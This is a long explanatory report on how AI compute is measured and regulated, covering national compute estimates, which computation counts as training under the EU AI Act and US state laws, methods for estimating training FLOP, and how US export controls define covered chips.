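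The median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's official total for the same date, 1,590 exaFLOP/s, equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The two figures come from very different methods, so their rough agreement is mildly reassuring. But they may not cover the same machines, since the official total may include older facilities and exclude smuggled chips.

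The shares vary widely depending on what is counted:

| What is counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top500 machines | November 2022 | 25% | 32% |
| Performance of Top500 machines | November 2022 | 44% | 11% |
| Public cloud regions with GPUs | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Public cloud regions with H100s | October 2023 | 89% | 0% |
| Peak performance of known GPU clusters | May 2025 | 75% | 15% |
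| Peak performance of chips supplied since 2022 | June 2026 | 72% | Under 10% |

The figures vary partly because they come from different dates, and the American build-out sped up after 2022. But the two Top500 rows cover the same machines on the same day, and the two cloud rows come from one census. In both pairs, China leads on the simple count but trails badly when the measure accounts for speed or chip quality.

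### Which computing counts as AI?

Measuring a country's total AI compute also requires separating AI from other computing. The OECD's blueprint gives two estimates of AI's share, under 15% of Google's energy use and 7–10% of computing budgets at one cloud provider's customers. Both predate the chatbot boom and are almost certainly too low today.

More recent figures tend to describe equipment rather than workloads. In Hohhot, for example, "intelligent" computing makes up 96% of the city's computing power. AI's share depends on the unit, so this figure does not mean that the share has jumped from about a tenth to nearly all. If AI chips use 10% of a data centre's electricity and perform fifty times as many operations per watt as the ordinary processors that use the rest, AI's share is 10% by energy and about 85% by operations.

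Measured capacity also depends on whether a definition counts specialised equipment, actual use or potential use. For example, a university might have 1,000 GPUs that spend 40% of their time on AI and the rest on physics simulations, along with 5,000 ordinary servers that spend 2% of their time on AI. An official who counts specialised equipment would report 1,000 GPUs. One who counts actual use would report the equivalent of 400 GPUs and 100 servers working full-time on AI. One who counts what the university could use for AI might include all the GPUs and servers.

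Epoch AI mostly classifies clusters by their equipment. It renamed its cluster database from "AI Supercomputers" to "GPU Clusters" because many such machines do work unrelated to AI. For example, Epoch AI described El Capitan as the largest public AI supercomputer because its chips suit AI, but the US government built it mainly for nuclear weapons simulations. Some clusters with suitable chips also lack the fast network that the most demanding AI jobs need.

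Counting only AI workloads would solve this problem, but companies rarely publish the information it requires. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the AI computing of the largest cloud companies into three main uses: renting chips to customers, developing the company's own models, and running AI within its products. Epoch AI can't tell which use is the largest. The products include the systems Google and Meta use to choose advertisements and posts. These systems are AI by any ordinary definition, but a minister who asks about national AI capacity probably isn't thinking of them.

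Officials can count equipment much more reliably than they can measure how it is used. Their totals are therefore closer to the compute a country could use for AI, if the equipment's owners chose to, than to the compute it is using for AI.

### What makes compute domestic?

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu propose three levels for judging whether a country has "compute sovereignty", or control over the compute it depends on. They ask how much AI compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

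The number of countries that qualify falls quickly if the cloud companies and chip suppliers must also be domestic. In one census, 33 countries had public cloud AI compute on their territory. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also had such compute controlled by domestic cloud companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so hardly any country outside the United States and China could qualify if the chips also had to come from a domestic supplier.

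The researchers caution that their census covers only large providers and may overlook useful local ones. But the ITU reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

Three facilities show how the levels separate. Details of the first two come from CNAS, and Epoch AI has studied the third:

| Facility | On national territory | Domestic owner or operator | Domestic chip supplier |
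|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Partly: the American company Oracle runs the cloud, with infrastructure from the Emirati group G42 | No: Nvidia |
| Adastra2, France | Yes | Yes: a French public body | No: AMD |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, China | Yes | Yes: Huawei | Yes: Huawei |

The Chinese facility passes all three tests, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A country can therefore have more control over its compute than another country while having less of it.

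Governments that build their own facilities usually still depend on foreign companies for equipment. The think tank CNAS tracks 185 government-backed AI projects worldwide. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre can end a country's reliance on American clouds but leave it dependent on American chips. But projects with no disclosed foreign partner have become more common, rising from 31% to 37% of the total between April and August 2026.

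Even the United States depends on foreign companies for its AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML was the only producer of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. If the definition of domestic compute also required chips to be made in the country, very little compute anywhere would count as fully domestic.

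The right level depends on what the government is worried about. Territory matters for enforcing laws, creating local jobs and giving users quick responses. Ownership matters if the government fears that a foreign company might withdraw its service or obey orders from its home country. The nationality of the chip supplier matters when equipment needs to be expanded or replaced.

Counting compute by ownership or by territory can give different totals, even for the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other American companies, such as xAI, owned some of the rest, so the American share by ownership was above 71%. But some of those chips were in data centres abroad and would count towards other countries' totals by territory.

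None of the three levels shows who uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and firms and universities in countries without AI data centres can do the same. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud computing exports. A researcher in a country with no AI chips may therefore have better access to compute than one in a country with many private clusters.

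China's total depends on whether compute is counted by location or by user, because Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres, particularly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that these rentals made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, so counting by user would raise the Chinese total by about 25%. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third, which would have meant an increase of over 50%, but it has since changed its model. Rentals are more important for the most advanced work because the rented chips are in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train leading models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

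National accountants face a similar problem with foreign-owned factories. They publish both gross domestic product, which is based on where production takes place, and gross national income, which is based on who receives the income. Compute statistics have no agreed equivalents. If Malaysia counted the chips on its territory and China counted the chips its companies used, adding the two totals would double-count the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

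## How do AI laws count the compute used to train a model?

Laws on AI models avoid most of the problems of national statistics because their thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train one model, rather than on the number of machines. The thresholds apply regardless of where the chips were, who owned them, or whether they were GPUs or CPUs. Software that makes a cluster twice as fast halves the training time but leaves the number of operations about the same.

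The OECD's definition is therefore little help in applying these laws. A regulator has to decide which operations belong to a model's training and how to count them, not whether a stack is specialised or efficient.

### Which thresholds apply?

The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10^25. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classified as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

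The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it has the burden of proof and must meet its obligations in the meantime. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

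A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and the number is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose.

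The European Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical of models with about a billion weights trained on large amounts of data. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, trained by academic and non-profit groups purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

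The remaining reference models show why the Commission preferred a compute threshold to a limit on size. One has 3.8 billion weights but is below the threshold because training it took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million weights but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used eleven times as much data.

American states set the threshold higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in Congress in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence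 Risk Evaluation Act, that uses the same number.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Text | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
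| Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Model normally counts as general-purpose | In use, not binding |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties, with more for large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties for large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

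### What counts as training?

A compute threshold is clear only if the rules define which computation to count. According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the EU's total includes computation used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Examples include pre-training (the main training run on a large body of data), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that an AI model produces).

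The European Commission turned this into more detailed accounting rules in its guidelines, which use "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but for the 10^23 threshold, it includes only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's weights.

California's law counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments.

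| Activity | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, under the general rule | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not need to count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Do not need to count | Not mentioned |
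| Training a "parent" model for distillation | Does not need to count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Do not need to count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Not training | Not training |

These rules matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The Commission's annex on training compute does not name reinforcement learning, but it requires providers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

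Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts and trains on the best one, each token kept therefore takes about 26 operations per weight, with 20 for generation and six for training. All 26 count towards the 10^25 threshold, but only the six for training clearly count towards the 10^23 threshold, because generation does not directly change the weights.

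Erben and colleagues would not have counted the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that a dataset keeps its value after the training run and can help train other models, so generating it is more like collecting data than training. They also doubt that anyone could count this compute reliably. The creators of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, used 17 models, many of them from companies that did not disclose how much compute they had used. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's recital explicitly lists synthetic data, so the Commission had little choice but to include at least some of it.

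The exemption for public data solves part of this problem, since developers often can't tell how someone else produced a public text. But a developer can apparently lower its compute total by publishing the synthetic data it trained on, even though this doesn't change the model's capabilities.

The Commission and Erben and colleagues also disagree about how to count compute for combined models. If a developer builds a model from the weights of ten others, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission counts the compute behind all ten, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because they expect such a model mostly to draw on existing capabilities. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule is harder to exploit,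 but it may overstate the combined model's capabilities.

Whether failed runs count is less clear than the table suggests. The Commission excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data, as well as research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. It does not discuss a main training run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy. A count based on chip-hours includes the work lost in the crash, unlike one based on the size of the model and its data.

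Inference counts when it is part of training, as in the reinforcement learning example, but not when the finished model answers users. Training after release by the same provider also counts, because the Commission treats all versions that follow from one pre-training run as a single model. A provider that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release and 3 × 10^24 on later improvements would have to notify the Commission, even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone. Counting training after release goes somewhat further than the recital's phrase "prior to deployment".

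### What if another company modifies the model?

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes a provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a company would have to train it on roughly five trillion more to reach that amount. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

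The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, a company adapting a large model would reach it with much less training data than one adapting a small model.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is usually stricter, because most such models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model whose training compute is undisclosed could become a provider, but it would not if it used the same amount to modify Llama.

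In California, by contrast, a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the 10^26 threshold. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore does not take on the original developer's duties.

### Two ways to estimate the total

No developer keeps a tally of every multiplication. The Commission accepts estimates based either on the model and its data or on the hardware. For a standard language model, the first method uses this formula:

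training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six in the formula is the number of operations per weight for each token. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra work of comparing distant parts of a very long text.

The formula can greatly overestimate compute for models that use only some of their weights at a time. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only a few of the network's specialised parts. Suppose such a model has 600 billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Someone who put all 600 billion weights into the formula would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was well above the threshold.

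Erben and colleagues therefore use only the active weights. They also adjust the formula when a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest. A frozen weight takes about four operations per token instead of six, because the computer does not have to calculate how to change it.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak rate and utilisation. It works for any training technique, because it depends only on how much the chips were used. But it can't easily separate activities that count from those that don't. If a cluster trains a model and runs safety tests on the same chips, the developer needs some other record to divide the total between training and testing.

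The peak rate also has to match the number format used in training. Using an H100's 8-bit rate for a 16-bit run would double the estimate.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as regulators' main method. It is simple, and companies are usually less secretive about their chips than about their model designs. But they would ask providers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them can reveal a mistake or a false declaration. In earlier research they cite, the two methods usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two.

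Even a small error can matter close to a threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the 10^25 threshold without knowing it. The Commission asks providers to document their assumptions and monitor their totals during training, which should catch some of these cases.

### How much compute did Llama 3.1 405B take?

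Meta released enough information about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate that accounts for the long texts used in about 5% of the training. They got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 7% more.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card lists about 30.8 million H100-hours. Dividing that by the 16,384 chips in the cluster gives 78 days, which is plausible for a model of this size. The H100's peak rate at 16 bits, the format Meta mainly used, is 989 trillion operations per second. The result then depends on utilisation:

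| Method | Assumption | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Model and data | Detailed calculation | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 100% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The first four results are between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. The last is above both, but it measures the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed. If a law counted capacity, the same model would cross the 10^26 threshold.

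The two methods give the same result at a utilisation of about 35%, or 37% with the detailed estimate. Both figures are ordinary for a large training run. The table includes a 50% row because the Commission assumes that figure in its worked examples. For Llama, 50% would be too high, and the result would just miss the simple estimate even with the 30% margin.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between two kinds of "compute budget" for customers of cloud companies. A theoretical budget is an estimate of how much computation a customer's rented machines could do, based on their specifications, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. An empirical budget uses measurements from the hardware, such as how busy each chip's cores were.

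Llama's 1.1 × 10^26 is a theoretical budget that assumes perfect utilisation. Assuming 40% utilisation gives a more realistic figure, but the budget is still theoretical until someone measures the chips' actual utilisation. Even an empirical budget can be too high for a legal count, because the customer may have used some of the operations for another job.

A theoretical budget can still rule customers out. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for a month can't have done more than about 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations on them, even at peak speed. A regulator looking for models above 10^25 could ignore that rental unless the company had other machines.

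### Could a regulator check the number?

Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need for a rough check of a customer's training compute. Heim and colleagues point out that billing records show which machines a customer rented and for how long. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That estimate looks cautious, because about 38,000 would be enough at the peak 16-bit speed the Commission uses.

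A large compute rental does not prove that the customer trained a large model. The customer could have trained several small models, run models for users, or left the chips idle. Patterns in power use and network traffic can help distinguish these cases. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job was using. Heim and colleagues warn that real clusters are more varied than the test data, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

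Customers could also split a training run among several cloud companies. If two companies each supplied 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model, neither would see a run above 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to track the rate of computation as well as the total, since renting an unusually large amount of computing power can be a warning sign before the total reaches the threshold.

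For the EU, jurisdiction may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that the Commission's authority to demand cloud companies' data is unclear. They suggest providers could voluntarily ask their cloud company to confirm their compute figures. Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers have declared, and protect employees who report violations.

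These checks are much better at finding large false declarations than small ones. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have difficulty claiming it used only 5 × 10^24. If a developer used 1.1 × 10^25 and reported 9 × 10^24, however, the difference would be within the normal error of the estimate.

### Do the thresholds still pick out the right models?

Training compute is a proxy for capability, but developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. If better algorithms cut the required compute by three quarters, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B with about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the EU's threshold.

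This is less damaging to the European law than it seems, because "high-impact capabilities" means those of the most advanced models at the time, not a fixed level of ability. A model that matches a leading one from 2024 may no longer qualify. Erben and colleagues add that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to make stronger models, not to use less compute. The largest training runs are therefore still a reasonable place to look for the strongest models.

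The reply fails if the worry is about a specific danger. If a certain level of skill in biology makes a model dangerous, models trained with less compute will also be dangerous once they reach that level, unless society has found a defence. Lowering the threshold would cover those models but also many harmless ones, and Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort. Under the AI Act, the Commission can instead designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

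Distillation makes the gap between compute and capability wider. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 400 billion weights writes two trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion weights learns from them:

| Step | Operations | Does it count for the student in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
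| Writing the data | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes, if the data stays private |
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

The student's total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although its abilities depend partly on the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. Publishing the data would reduce the total to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Leaving the teacher's training out of the student's compute total is reasonable if the purpose is to identify frontier models, because the teacher is itself above the threshold and is probably the stronger model. It is less satisfactory if the student is nearly as capable and its developer takes fewer precautions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

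Heavy use of inference is a harder problem, because a model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times, and none of that compute counts towards the training total. Erben and colleagues reply that this compute is used after training, often by other companies, and so falls outside a threshold aimed at model developers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents a shift since early 2025 towards refining models after initial training and using extra computation when they run (inference), which weakens that reply. Refinement counts towards the training total, but extra inference does not, and raising or lowering the training threshold would not fix that. Designation is again the better remedy in the AI Act, because the criteria on the European Commission's page include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

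Low-precision arithmetic is a weaker objection. Training at 8 bits instead of 16 can halve the time a job takes without changing the number of operations. Erben and colleagues report that models trained at 32 bits perform only slightly better than models trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits. The European Commission's instruction to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, is therefore sensible for the usual formats.

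More extreme formats could make compute harder to count. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. That would reduce the total for a model of Llama's size and data from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings, not from a count of operations. An addition counts as one operation however little electricity it uses, so a law that counts operations should not reduce the total by that much.

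The EU's text refers only to floating-point operations, so it is unclear whether the integer operations used in some low-precision methods count. California avoids this problem by including both.

### Would another measure work better?

A law could instead base its limit on the cost of training. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, using a 2024 estimate. Dollars are easier to understand than exponents, but each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations as the year before, so the same budget would buy about two and a half times as many after three years. Regulators would also have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

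The first version of New York's law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both conditions. As compute prices fell, a model would have needed more FLOP each year to meet the cost condition.

Regulators could also measure a model's capabilities directly with benchmarks, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Results also vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer could train a model to underperform. Compute is a better first filter because a company has to reserve chips before a training run. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the main run that it will cross the compute threshold. Benchmarks are more useful after training, for deciding whether a model that crossed the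 threshold deserves closer attention.

### Should the EU raise its threshold?

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that it would cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number regulators could examine properly. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for planning, and even the low end is more models than they wanted regulators to examine.

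The compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to a study by Erben and colleagues. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also considered tying it to the largest known training run, but warned that this would make planning difficult and might tempt leading companies to time their disclosures to influence it.

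Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

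By April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, because the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

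The case for raising the EU AI Act's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is strong if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, which the Act uses to define high-impact capabilities. But models between the two values would no longer be automatically presumed to have those capabilities. The Commission would have to find the dangerous ones itself and rely more on designation, which requires evidence about each model.

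A European threshold of 10^26 operations would match the American number but might not cover the same models. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The Commission's rules count both, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold. California's law does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that only the 9 × 10^25 training operations count and that the model falls below the threshold.

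## How do export controls decide which chips are covered?

Regulators of AI models can add up the operations in a finished training run, but a new chip hasn't performed any yet. US export controls therefore define compute by what a chip could do, using published figures. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, tells exporters to use the highest speed that the maker claims in a manual or brochure.

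### Two numbers from a data sheet

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The official formula counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, because each step contains two operations. This normally gives the same rate as the data sheet. The exporter adds up the TPPs of all the chip's processing units and, if the chip works with several number formats, uses the format with the highest TPP. Rates that depend on sparsity don't count, so the H100's relevant 8-bit rate is 1,979, not the headline 3,958.

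Multiplying by the bit length removes much of the ambiguity in peak rates. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP is about 15,830 either way.

The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only processing dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count, so a maker can't lower the density by adding memory. Published specifications give these results for the H100 and for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China:

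| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |

The 2023 rule has two levels of control. The stricter level covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 far exceeds all three thresholds.

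Chips at the milder level can go to China if the exporter notifies the bureau and the bureau does not object within 25 days. This level starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Neither level covers the H20, because its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2.

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This keeps ordinary gaming cards off the list, but it makes a chip's legal status depend on how the company advertises it as well as on numerical thresholds.

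### How the line moved

The US government has changed which layers of the stack it tests several times since 2022:

| Date | Main test | Layers added or removed | Products near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 and fast links | Arithmetic and links | A800 and H800, just under it |
| October 2023 | TPP, alone or with density | Links removed, silicon area added | H20, just under it |
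| April 2025 | Memory speed, link speed or both | Memory added, links restored | RTX6000D, just under it |
| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Arithmetic and memory, with no limit on links | H200 and AMD's MI325X, already on sale |
| November 2026 | More than 12 million TPP supplied to Chinese and some other companies | Use of chips in data centres added | None yet |

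The original controls applied to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added fast chips, and computers containing them, to the control list and said that officials would normally refuse a licence. Chips were covered only if they had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm Arent Fox, gives the link threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, totalled across all connections except those to memory.

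These thresholds closely match Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400. It then cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 to make the H800. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but exporting it was legal because its links were slow enough.

Slower links make it harder to train a large model across many chips, but engineers can partly compensate with software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using programs that exchanged data while the chips were still calculating. The hardware limit therefore restricted Chinese developers less than one would expect from the figure of 400.

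The 2022 rule also defined a supercomputer, based on the performance of the whole system. It must reach at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 1,500 H100s would meet the 64-bit threshold at peak speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that computers joined over the internet across long distances would not count.

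### Why did officials replace link speed with density?

By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had found that chips outside the 2022 rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau's summary of the changes says that it removed link speed from the test and added performance density to prevent future workarounds. Removing link speed brought both the A800 and H800 under the controls.

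The density test is meant to stop a company from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer splits an H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but its density is still 19.4, so the strict level covers it. The designer would have to split the H100 into ten, each with a TPP of about 1,583, to get below 1,600. The buyer would then need ten times as many chips and lose more time to communication between them.

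A company can also lower the density by reducing a chip's performance without shrinking its die. Nvidia did this with the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's but only 15% of its TPP. Nvidia kept the fast links, whose speed was no longer a criterion in the rule, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100.

That made the H20 poor for training but good for inference, where speed often depends on how quickly the chip can fetch a model's weights from memory. In the earlier example of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights serving one user, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to fetch the weights for each token, while an H20 would need 17.5. The H20 would therefore have answered that user faster, although the rule treated it as a much weaker chip.

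### Memory enters the test

A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an AI chip's processor, to the control list as a separate product, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it did not stop Nvidia from exporting the H20, which had the same kind of memory already attached.

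In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 to China, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement by letter, so the H20 needed a licence even though it still met the published limits on TPP and density. Reuters reported that the memory bandwidth limit was 1,400 gigabytes per second, and that Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX6000D, reached 1,398.

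The requirement was not a permanent ban. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would be granted licences for the H20.

### The H200 and a limit on what may go

The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, far above the 2023 threshold, and faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second.

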